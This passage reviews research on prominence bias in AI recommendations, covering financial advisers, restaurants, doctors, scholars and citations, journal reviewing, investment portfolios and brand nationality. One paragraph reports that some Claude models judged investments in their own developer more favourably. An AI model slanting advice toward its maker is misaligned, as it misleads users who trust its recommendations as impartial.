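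Firm size explains much of this. A firm with thousands of employees has more chances to get into trouble than a firm with five, and the models favored large firms when answering from memory. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% have a disclosure. These firms made up 55% of GPT-5.6 Terra's matched picks from memory, so a random set of firms with the same mix of sizes would have a disclosure rate of roughly 12% to 15%. More than half of the excess over the market rate therefore comes from size. In their abstract, Ibrahim and Zaki report the excess as 3.6 times the base rate "even after adjusting for firm size", but 3.6 is the unadjusted ratio of 18.3% to 5.1%. The comparison among large firms only is as follows.

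| Firms with more than 100 employees | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| All in the registry | 22.6% |
| Open-weight model, from memory | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from memory | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 8.8% |

Even this comparison doesn't fully control for size, because "more than 100 employees" includes both regional firms and national giants. If the models mostly name giants, size could still explain part of the remaining excess. The excess also depends on a few firms that GPT-5.6 Terra recommended repeatedly. When each large firm is counted once, 29.2% of the model's 65 picks had a disclosure, which is not statistically distinguishable from 22.6%. Repeated recommendations matter to users, who are more likely to encounter those firms, but they don't show that fame is associated with misconduct across firms in general.

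Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that misconduct can make a firm better known, because a fine or a lawsuit produces news coverage. If a model is trained on that coverage, the extra mentions could make the firm easier for it to recall. This remains an interpretation, because nobody has counted how often the firms with misconduct disclosures appear in the training text or how many of those mentions concern misconduct. Researchers could do this count with an open training text such as OLMo's.

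With search, the recommended firms had cleaner records than the market. The improvement came partly from a shift to smaller local firms, as large firms fell from 55% to 13% of the matched picks. The large firms the assistant still named also had cleaner records than other large firms. The assistant cited adviser registries among its sources, so it may have seen disclosures and avoided firms that had them. Alternatively, searches for an adviser in a particular city may bring up small local firms, most of which have nothing to disclose. That would explain the shift to smaller firms but not the cleaner records of the large ones, although that result rests on few firms (44 when each is counted once).

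A disclosure is a rough measure of quality. The audit gives a criminal conviction and a minor regulatory sanction the same weight, and a clean record doesn't show that a firm gives good advice.

### Restaurants

For restaurants, Google Maps review counts and star ratings allow a more direct comparison of fame and quality. Ibrahim and Zaki asked for restaurant recommendations in 13 metropolitan areas and compared the results with 216 restaurants drawn at random from city inspection lists, which averaged 4.42 stars and had a median of 357 reviews. They also ran six generic restaurant searches on Google Maps in each area.

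| | Median reviews, compared with the random sample | Average rating, compared with the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, from memory | 5.3 times | +0.07 stars |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from memory | 3.6 times | +0.10 stars |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 2.9 times | +0.11 stars |
| Google Maps results | 4.8 times | +0.17 stars |

Review counts and star ratings are on different scales, so Ibrahim and Zaki also measured both in standard deviations. The difference in review counts was 5.5 times the difference in ratings for the open-weight model. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it was 3.5 times from memory and 2.7 times with search. A restaurant's rating typically lies about 0.34 stars from the average, so the models could have found better-rated places.

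Caution about thin evidence doesn't explain the preference for places with many reviews. Under the assumptions used earlier for a newcomer's reviews, the average rating of a restaurant with 357 reviews already gets 99% of the weight, so another thousand reviews would barely increase that weight. Unless a restaurant's popularity indicates something that its star rating misses, the preference looks like prominence bias.

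People who use Google Maps already encounter this bias. Its results had more reviews than GPT-5.6 Terra's picks and slightly better ratings, so someone who switched from Google Maps to GPT-5.6 Terra would get slightly less famous restaurants. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the models inherited the skew. That is plausible for answers with search, but for answers from memory, the similarity may just mean that people both review and write about the places they visit most.

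### When the doctor's rating is in the prompt

Doctors' real records are hard to judge, but an experiment can use invented ones. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) used the same method as in their hotel experiment with Ali. Six small open models and GPT-4o-mini each chose among five invented family doctors 3,024 times, for a patient who was new in town, chronically ill or uninsured. Every doctor was board-certified and nearby, and the other details varied at random.

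| Feature | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| $190 fee instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Last in the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
| Recent review instead of one from 11 months ago | +3.8 points |
| University hospital affiliation | +0.3 points* |

*The data can't distinguish this effect from zero.

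The models followed ratings and prices when they had them, as they did with hotels. Affiliation with a university hospital made no difference on average, although academic physicians made up half or more of the chatbots' picks in the audit by Oca and colleagues. That audit tested older chatbots, and the profiles the models compared here didn't name any hospital, which may explain the contrast. It could also be that academic physicians are easier to find or recall than other doctors, but no more likely to be chosen once a model is comparing candidates.

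The doctors' names had small effects on the recommendations. Female names raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.5 points, and Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by nearly 3 points compared with white names. This is the opposite of the skew among real orthopedic surgeons. The models also favored some names over others that signaled the same sex and ethnicity. Gillani and Baig think familiarity with particular names may play a part, so the group effects are imprecise. The models mentioned sex or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave.

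The preference for 400 reviews over 12 is mostly defensible, because 12 reviews is a small sample. Under the earlier formula, a 4.7 rating is worth about 4.53 stars with 12 reviews and 4.69 with 400. Given how strongly ratings affected the models' choices, that difference would justify a preference of about 10 points for a doctor rated 4.7, and less for lower-rated doctors.

Newer models may go well beyond that. Gillani and Baig also ran a small pilot with four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, on 50 of the choices. The models picked a doctor 5% to 11% of the time when the doctor had 12 reviews and 29% to 34% of the time when the doctor had 400, a gap of 19 to 27 points. With so few choices, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and the pilot ran inside a coding tool with different settings from the main experiment. All four models saw the same 50 choices, so their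 agreement could partly reflect which doctors happened to have the most reviews.

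## Do models favor eminent people and prestigious institutions?

Scholars are a good test case, because public databases record nearly everyone who publishes and how often others cite them. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) used such records to check whom six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral recommend as experts in physics. Three times a day for a month, they asked the models for the most influential physicists, for experts in a subfield or a decade, for early-career and senior researchers, and for people similar to a given scholar. They compared the people named with everyone who has published in American Physical Society (APS) journals.

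The recommended physicists had more publications, more citations and longer careers than APS authors in general. Google's Gemma 2 included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations. When asked for the top five experts, senior scholars or people similar to famous ones, models often recommended physicists who ranked above the 78th percentile on every measure.

That isn't bias in itself. Someone who asks for the five most influential physicists wants famous people and should get names far above the 78th percentile. The comparison group also includes people who may have published in these journals only once, as students.

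Requests for early-career researchers are a better test, since a long and famous career should count against a candidate. Barolo and colleagues counted people as early-career if they had been publishing for less than ten years. The best model matched the requested career stage only a little over half the time. Five models gave usable answers to requests for both early-career and senior researchers, and all five did better with senior researchers. The models may have trouble recalling early-career researchers because less has been written about them.

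A larger audit with the same title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found a similar weakness. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent nearly 929,000 requests to 43 models, posing as a doctoral student seeking an advisor or a director seeking to hire. The models recommended people at the right career stage 33 percentage points more often when asked for senior professors than when asked for junior ones. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct, though, because the audit accepted someone as junior only within ten years of their first publication. A junior professor who first published as a doctoral student can easily be past that.

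In this audit, larger and proprietary models named more real people, but their lists were not clearly more representative of the field. To be fully representative, a list would have to draw a third of its names from the least-published third of all scholars, though few students would want an advisor from that group.

Users have little control over how famous the recommended people are. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models on recommending physics scholars. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed the names between runs but didn't bring in a wider range of scholars. Web search, which they tested on two Gemini 2.5 models, made the recommended scholars slightly more alike in their careers and less diverse in gender and ethnicity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that search favors people with a strong web presence, who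 tend to be senior or based in rich countries. When models recommended financial advisers, by contrast, search brought in smaller firms.

### Does the list look like the field?

The audits disagree about gender, ethnicity and country. In Barolo and colleagues' audit, models named too many scholars with White names and too few with Asian names, while the share of women roughly matched the APS records. US-based scholars made up 30% of APS authors but more than half of the recommendations.

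Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important scholars in each of four branches of AI. The gender, race and country of the people named did not differ significantly from the real distribution. All three models named slightly more people from developing countries than the benchmark included, though this could be chance.

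But the "real distribution" in that study was a list of 50 important scholars per field, which Tian and colleagues compiled by sorting scholars by citations and then screening them by hand. So the models' lists resembled the elite of AI research, whereas Barolo and colleagues compared their models' lists with everyone in a field. Both results can be true if the elite is less diverse than the field.

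### What models remember about scholars

Eminent scholars may come up so often partly because models have more information about them. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, picked 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions, half from the most-cited quarter and half from the least-cited. They gave three models each researcher's name and field and asked for the main coauthors, without web search. The score is roughly the share of real coauthors that a model named.

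| Model | Most cited, loose matching | Least cited, loose matching | Most cited, strict matching | Least cited, strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The main results use the loose matching, which treats surnames as different as Wang and Yang as a match. This inflates every score, and it probably helps famous researchers most, because their long coauthor lists offer more chances for an accidental match. But the gap became proportionally wider for all three models with strict matching, so accidental matches are unlikely to explain it. Kalhor and Mashhadi also dropped answers in which a model declined or named nobody in the records. If models failed in this way more often with obscure researchers, the true gap is wider than the reported one.

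DeepSeek R1, by far the largest of the three, did best on famous researchers but hardly better than Mixtral on obscure ones. Extra capacity doesn't help much if the training text contains little about a person. Kalhor and Mashhadi report some exceptions, such as clinical medicine and Sub-Saharan Africa, where DeepSeek R1 showed no clear gap. These exceptions appeared when they checked the answers against Google Scholar but not against OpenAlex, a database with far longer coauthor lists.

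A model that has so little information about a scholar's work can hardly judge whether that work suits a request, although recalling someone's coauthors is a different task from recommending that person.

### Which papers models cite

Models also favor famous papers. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, had models suggest references for recent papers and compared them with the references the human authors had chosen. The models favored highly cited work even more than the humans did. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a partly overlapping group, concludes that this reinforces the Matthew effect, the tendency of credit to go to scientists who already have it. The sociologist Robert Merton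 named the effect in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular and older papers more than the humans had. The difference was larger when the purpose was to contrast the paper with other work, where human authors more often cite something recent and little known. (The evidence on age is mixed, since *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes the suggestions in the work of Algaba and colleagues as more recent than the humans' choices.)

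However, human authors often favor people in their own circle of coauthors when they cite. The models in the study by Liu and colleagues chose authors further from that circle. A researcher without connections might therefore do better with a model than with a human author, but only if they have a well-cited paper.

Tian and colleagues contradict themselves on citations. In their abstract, they write that models tend to recommend papers with more citations. In their results, the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers, and they reject the hypothesis that models favor highly cited work. Both statements provide little evidence about prominence bias, because the benchmark consisted largely of the most-cited papers in each field, whose citation counts are hard to exceed. Tian and colleagues also treated any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as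 an error, so obscure recommendations could not appear in the comparison.

### Swapping the credentials

A famous paper may simply be better, so a fair test has to separate a paper from its reputation. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, did this with 250 research questions in computer science. For each question, a model saw ten papers and had to recommend one. It saw the title and abstract of each paper, along with where it had appeared, how often others had cited it, and the authors' names, affiliations and h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

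They then swapped these credentials between high-ranking and low-ranking papers without changing the titles or abstracts. The table shows the picks of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Original rank of the paper | Share of candidates | Share of picks with its own credentials | Share of picks after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
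| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Newly published | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

With three top papers and two low-ranking ones in each list, a top paper had about a 17% chance of being picked and a low-ranking paper about 6%. After the swap, each had a 10% or 11% chance. If the effects of credentials and content multiply, better credentials alone raised a paper's chance by a factor of about 1.7, and any advantage in its title and abstract raised it by a factor of about 1.8. These figures are rough because three papers can't be swapped one-for-one with two.

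Jinadu and colleagues give more weight to the finding that 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a model can change its pick even when the prompt stays the same. Only 40.9% of the changed picks went to a paper with better credentials than the original pick, which they attribute to the swap scattering picks across the list. The shift in shares is clearer evidence, because random variation would not consistently move picks away from the top papers.

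Inventing prestige had much less effect. When middle-ranking papers received inflated h-indices and citation counts, elite affiliations and elite venues, their share of the picks rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance. Their picks changed after the swap 22% and 25% of the time, compared with 63% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

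In a pilot with three small models, publication venue was the credential that mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indices and then citations. The authors' institutions made almost no difference, perhaps because the other credentials carry much of the same information more directly.

Telling the models to ignore prestige partly helped. A strongly worded instruction to judge only the abstract cut the share of changed picks from 44.2% to 31.4%, and the share of explanations that mentioned credentials from 31.6% to 7.6%. Mentions of prestige fell much more sharply than its influence, so the models' explanations are no more reliable a guide here than they were for hotels. A milder instruction slightly increased the changes in the three most advanced models, although the increase was clear only when Jinadu and colleagues pooled them.

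### The same manuscript from Harvard and from Bridgewater State

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested whether an author's university affects how a model judges a whole paper. They paired ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with every combination of 40 invented author names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State, and California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini judged each version 50 times on each of five tasks, sometimes as the journal's editor and sometimes as a specialist reviewer. The study collected 402,500 responses, including those to anonymous versions used for comparison.

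| Outcome | Effect of a less prestigious university |
|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −1.0% |
| Reviewer's quality score | −0.6% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points, from 6.7% to 7.2% |
| Editor rejects without review | +0.02 points* |

*The data can't distinguish this effect from zero.

The lower quality scores are the most reliable result, and the editor's scores fell in all three scientific fields studied. The effect on rejections is barely statistically significant. Howell and colleagues used papers that a leading journal had already accepted, so few were close to rejection and an author's university had little chance to change the decision. The editor's rejection rate stayed at almost exactly 10%, which would happen if the model rejected the same one of the ten papers nearly every time, whoever wrote it.

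The gender and race suggested by names mattered less, with average effects of 0.3% or smaller on the quality scores and no clear effect on rejections. But women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The difference was 1.6 percentage points in rejections and remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Howell and colleagues' main result is that naming the author at all cut the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, a quarter of the average. By these estimates, even an author at Bridgewater State did better than an anonymous one. However, each task had only 500 responses to anonymous versions, so a simple margin of error for their rejection rate would be over 2 points, although comparing named and anonymous versions of the same paper may narrow it.

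The 1% penalty and the seemingly larger effect in paper recommendation come from different tasks. When a reviewer scores one paper at a time, losing a fraction of a point may not change the decision. If an editor ranked many similar papers by score and kept the best few, the same fraction could decide which papers get in, much as a brand name decided the choice between identical creams.

The audit covered a single model, which OpenAI released in 2024. Howell and colleagues cite two other experiments that suggest the preference is more general. In one, models rated more than 1,000 economics papers. They could tell better work from worse, but they gave higher ratings when the author was a prominent man or came from an elite university than when the paper was anonymous. In the other, nine models judged machine-learning papers and consistently favored highly ranked institutions.

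Human reviewers have the same bias. In a randomized trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people at top institutions. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers judge their manuscripts, so we can't tell from their audit whether using a model would make a journal's decisions more or less fair. A model is easier to blind than a person because it receives only the text the journal gives it, but it may still recognize the work. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles until Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts.

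### Universities and job candidates

None of these experiments asked a model which university to apply to, and none varied the university or past employer on a job applicant's résumé, so they can't show whether prestige helps in either case. The hiring audits that Howell and colleagues summarize mostly changed applicants' names to signal race and gender. Some found racial and gender disparities, while an audit of more recent models found a modest preference for women and non-White candidates.

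Howell and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid demographic bias but not bias toward prestigious institutions. The small effects of gender and race in their own audit would fit this explanation, but the researchers infer it from the pattern across studies and did not test it.

In a side experiment, they had another model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 imaginary CVs for the same names, fields and universities. It gave people at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, which is realistic, but it also made them tenured far more often, when in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model that filled gaps in real applications with such assumptions would disadvantage graduates of little-known universities, but the experiment did not test whether models do this when judging applicants.

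Any such bias would probably affect who gets hired, because people tend to follow a model's advice. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which people followed biased hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### When is eminence a fair signal?

Whether it is reasonable to favor prestige depends partly on what other information is available. A reader can tell little from an abstract about whether a result will hold up, but if a demanding conference accepted the paper, experts have probably read all of it. A careful reader choosing between two abstracts might reasonably pick the one from the better conference. This is a partial defense of the models that Jinadu and colleagues tested, but those models were asked for the paper that best addressed a question, and an author's h-index has little to do with that.

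The defense should be weaker when the model has the whole manuscript. Howell and colleagues argue that a university's name then carries no information about the work, because the text is identical in every version. This goes slightly too far. The model saw each version separately and couldn't know that the others existed. Even a full text doesn't show whether the researchers collected the data carefully, so giving some weight to their laboratory's record could be reasonable.

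If that were the explanation, the penalty should be largest in fields where the laboratory matters most. Howell and colleagues suggest that a university's name is more informative in biology, which needs expensive equipment, than in social science, where readers can often check a claim against public data. But the editor's penalty for a less prestigious university was 1.7% in the social sciences, 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. With only three or four papers per field, this is weak evidence, but it fits a general respect for famous universities better than a judgment about equipment.

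Eminence can also be a fair signal of a quality other than the one the user needs. A Nobel Prize is excellent evidence of past achievement, but it doesn't show that the winner has time for a new doctoral student. If a user asks for early-career researchers and the model recommends famous professors, the answer is clearly wrong, however good the professors' work is.

Citation counts are useful evidence of a paper's quality because many researchers have read the paper and separately decided to cite it. They become less useful if researchers cite what a model suggests and the model suggests what people already cite. If a paper's count grows from 100 to 200 in that way, the second hundred citations show that the paper is well known but add almost no evidence of its quality.

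## Do models favor large companies and companies from particular countries?

Choosing a company to invest in differs from choosing a hotel, because the price of a share already reflects how good people think the company is. Apple may be an excellent business, but that alone doesn't make its shares a better purchase than those of a small manufacturer priced for modest results. An investor with no special knowledge therefore has little reason to put a larger percentage of their money into Apple than Apple makes up of the total stock market. Most audits lack a baseline for how much a famous name should get, but audits of investment advice can use this percentage.

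### How much goes into Apple

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 for investment plans. The 16,200 prompts varied details such as the budget, time horizon and investor's appetite for risk. When asked for stocks, Qwen-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, put 31.57% of the money into Apple. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount invested for every model, and Apple was among the top two for six of the seven. GPT-4o named only three or four stocks per answer and included Microsoft about 83% of the time.

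The Apple figure applies only to people who ask for individual stocks. When asked for a mixed portfolio, Qwen-Plus put 65% of the money into mutual funds, which spread it over many companies.

Zhi and colleagues summarize the concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets the same amount and approaches 1 when a few get nearly everything. The average for stocks was 0.95. But they calculated it only over products that a model named at least once, so rare mentions of small companies push the score up. A model that recommended only ten stocks, all equally often, would score 0. If it also named 1,000 other stocks once for every 1,000 mentions of each favorite, it would score 0.90, even though it would be recommending small companies slightly more often.

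A market-weighted index is a better comparison. It holds each company in proportion to the total value of its shares, so large companies dominate it too. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the ten largest may make up 30% or more, according to *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026). Qwen-Plus gave Apple alone roughly the same share as those ten companies have together in the index.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, compared chatbots' investment advice with a benchmark fund that tracks shares from around the world. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people of different ages and attitudes to risk, and looked inside any recommended funds to see which companies the money would reach. More than 93% went to US shares, compared with 59% in the world fund. Up to 28% went to the three most heavily traded shares, compared with 9% in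 the fund. In a later check, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also exceeded the benchmark.

Trading volume is only a rough measure of prominence, and the dollar amount may have led the models to assume an American investor. The extra concentration did not detectably improve risk-adjusted returns over the following 18 months. Returns on the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios were statistically indistinguishable from the world fund's, and Copilot's were worse.

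### Separating a preference from the evidence

A model might recommend Apple because of good news about the company rather than a preference for large companies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to separate these explanations by giving models balanced evidence. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent arguments for and against buying each of 427 stocks, with every argument predicting a price change of exactly 5%. Six other models then received equal numbers of buy and sell arguments, in random order, and had to choose whether to buy or sell. If a model keeps making the same choice about a stock, something other than the balance of arguments must be causing it, presumably the model's existing associations with the company.

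Each model decided ten times whether to buy or sell each stock. The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. For example, eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6.

| Model | Largest quarter of companies | Second | Third | Smallest quarter | Significant gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | Yes |
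| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Mistral 24B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | No |

Lee and colleagues tested the gap between each model's highest and lowest quarters, which makes a significant result more likely. If they had corrected for the six possible pairs of quarters, Llama 4 Scout's gap would not have been significant, but the other three models' gaps still would have been.

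They describe the result as a preference for large companies, which they attribute to the greater amount of text about such companies. But the score measures how consistently a model decides, whether for or against a stock, so two buys and eight sells give the same 0.6 as eight buys and two sells. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that four of the models decided more consistently about larger companies. A model that tossed a coin would score about 0.25, so GPT-4.1 was only weakly consistent about companies of any size. All 427 stocks had also been in the S&P 500 for five years, so even the smallest quarter consists of large companies by ordinary standards.

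When Lee and colleagues gave a model only arguments against its usual choice, nearly every decision changed. But with two arguments for that choice and three against, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout seldom changed their decisions. Ratings changed models' choices more easily in the skincare experiments, perhaps because ratings are easier to compare than opposing stories about a company's future.

The models did not share a favorite sector. DeepSeek-V3 was most consistent about technology companies, Qwen3-235B about utilities, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash about energy. The models tended to favor the argument that a falling stock will recover over the argument that a rising stock will keep rising, significantly so in four of the six. This result is compatible with the trend chasing that Winder and colleagues report, because they measured how heavily people had traded a stock, not whether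 its price had risen.

### Advice from 2026 models

No one seems to have repeated the size test on a 2026 model. In the closest study, *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 US adults write their own requests and sent these to GPT-5.2. The advice favored diversified funds over individual stocks, and results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Someone who followed the advice would own large companies in roughly the same proportions as the market. However, the survey told people to ask how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options, which invites an answer about funds. A request for five promising stocks might still bring up Apple and Microsoft.

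Recommending funds could just move the preference from famous companies to famous fund managers. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7% of answers and iShares in 3.4%, although fewer than 3% of people had mentioned any specific product. Vanguard is known for low fees, so naming it may be good advice. To separate the effect of fame from that of low fees, someone would have to offer a model equally cheap funds from a lesser-known firm.

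Recent models are positive about large companies. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time, so asking a second model adds little. But the list included no small companies, so the data can't show whether the models favored large companies or stocks in general.

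Some models may also favor the company that made them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), three Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the prompt mentioned investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when it mentioned other companies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. Fame can't easily explain this pattern, since Google is the best known of the three companies.

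### Foreign companies and missing news

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) found that an American model, GPT-4.1, was more optimistic about Chinese companies than a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Both models predicted what the share prices of nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen would be in six months. GPT-4.1's predictions were higher than DeepSeek R1's by about 12.5% of the average share price, and its errors were larger. Investors usually show the opposite bias, favoring companies from their own country.

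The American model was probably more optimistic because it lacked bad news about the companies. Its optimism was greatest for companies whose negative coverage was mostly in Chinese media, and it was pessimistic where the missing news was good. The difference between the models disappeared when Cao and colleagues added Chinese news to the prompt. There was also no difference for US companies or for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a company's apparent nationality alone does not explain it.

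These forecasts are about companies that the researchers named. When someone asks about an obscure company by name, a model's ignorance can help the company, but in an open-ended request it would more likely keep the company off the list.

### Global and local brands

Research on nationality in product recommendations began with the simpler contrast between global and local brands. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4o and three small open models sentences about brands such as Nike, "a global brand", or Jmofs, "a local brand in Nigeria". Each sentence had a gap for the model to fill with a positive, negative or neutral word, such as "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". All four models tended to choose more positive words for global brands. The association was modest, with a correlation of 0.19 for GPT-4o and less than 0.1 for the others.

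Unfamiliar names don't fully explain this. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues replaced the names with just "global brand" or "local brand", GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.39. So the word "local" itself seems to have counted against a brand, perhaps because people write more enthusiastically about global ones.

In another experiment, the prompt named the buyer's country and said that a global and a local brand would cost the same. Three of the four models then mostly recommended the local brand.

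| Model | Recommended the local brand |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | 23% |

GPT-4o's average combines very different results for different products. The model chose local brands at least 99% of the time for shoes, clothing and drinks, but under 2% of the time for electronics. Few countries have a local phone maker that matches Samsung, so favoring foreign electronics may be sensible. However, the prompts named no brands, and a model that recommends "a local brand" may be unable to name one.

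### The ChoiceEval audit

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, tested which names models actually give. Their audit, ChoiceEval, covers ten topics, including running shoes, hotel chains and universities. For each topic, they had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each of nine types of user, such as budget-conscious or environmentally minded buyers, which makes 2,070 questions. In March 2025, they put these to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in English from Sweden, and kept the top five names in each answer. (Four of the seven authors work at a company called Stupid Human.)

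The favorites hardly depended on the type of user. All three models included Tesla in about 90% of their answers on electric cars. Each model's favorite appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers, averaged over the ten topics.

To measure regional preference, Rienecker and colleagues divided the number of American names by the number of European or Asian ones. They averaged the logarithms of these ratios over the user types, and the table shows the averages converted back into ratios. A ratio of 3 means American names appeared three times as often.

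| Topic | US to Europe: Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek | US to Asia: Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 13 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 12 | 18 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Universities | 12 | 8.6 | 13 | 42 | 140 | 140 |
| Weekend cities | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |

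The paper's discussion describes the ratios for the two American models as near or above 7 to 1 in every comparison, which doesn't fit its results for electric cars or smartphones. The difference between American and Chinese models is also less general than the headline suggests. DeepSeek had the smallest American tilt in 9 of the 16 comparisons, and the difference is largest for weekend cities. Without that topic, DeepSeek's average tilt toward American over Asian names is the same as Gemini's.

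American companies lead some of these markets, so a ratio above 1 does not necessarily indicate bias. Rienecker and colleagues therefore checked several topics against outside data. Four of the ten best-selling running shoe brands are American, three are European and three are Asian. The top ten in the QS university ranking include four American and five European universities. By those standards, the models named too many American shoe brands and far too many American universities.

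The comparison for weekend cities is weaker. Rienecker and colleagues point out that eight of the ten cities with the most international visitors are in Asia, but people rarely cross the world for a weekend. Gemini suggested Asheville, North Carolina, most often, which is a good choice for someone in Atlanta but not for someone in Stockholm. Similarly, the phone company each of the three models recommended most often was Verizon or T-Mobile, and a carrier is useful only where it operates. Much of the tilt toward the United States may therefore come from an assumption that people who write in English live there.

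*Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger contrast between American and Chinese models, using 1,909 English queries. Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of their answers, while international models did so in 31.2%. The rates for Western brands were much closer (81.3% and 72.1%). A model's origin can therefore strongly affect which brands it mentions, even when the language of the question stays the same.

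### Changing the language and the location

Someone in Norway who asks in Norwegian differs from ChoiceEval's imaginary users in both language and location. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) varied the two separately. In August 2026, Żatuchin used ChatGPT without logging in, through internet connections in four cities, and asked it to recommend accounting software for freelancers. Each combination of language and city had six runs. The table shows how many runs named the leading local product and how many named the leading global one.

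| Connection | Local product, asked in English | Local product, asked in the local language | Global product, asked in English | Global product, asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 3 (Lexware) | 6 | 6 (FreshBooks) | 0 |
| Oslo | 1 (Fiken) | 6 | 6 (FreshBooks) | 0 |
| Istanbul | 0 (Paraşüt) | 6 | 6 (FreshBooks) | 0 |
| Tallinn | 0 (Merit Aktiva) | 6 | 6 (FreshBooks) | 1 (Xero) |

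Location determined which country's products appeared in ChatGPT's answers, but whether it looked for local products at all depended on the language of the question. A question in Turkish from Berlin mostly brought up German products, described in Turkish, and a question in Russian from Tallinn brought up Estonian products but no Russian ones. Two of the six English answers in Tallinn noted that Estonian tax rules favored local software, but then named five foreign products.

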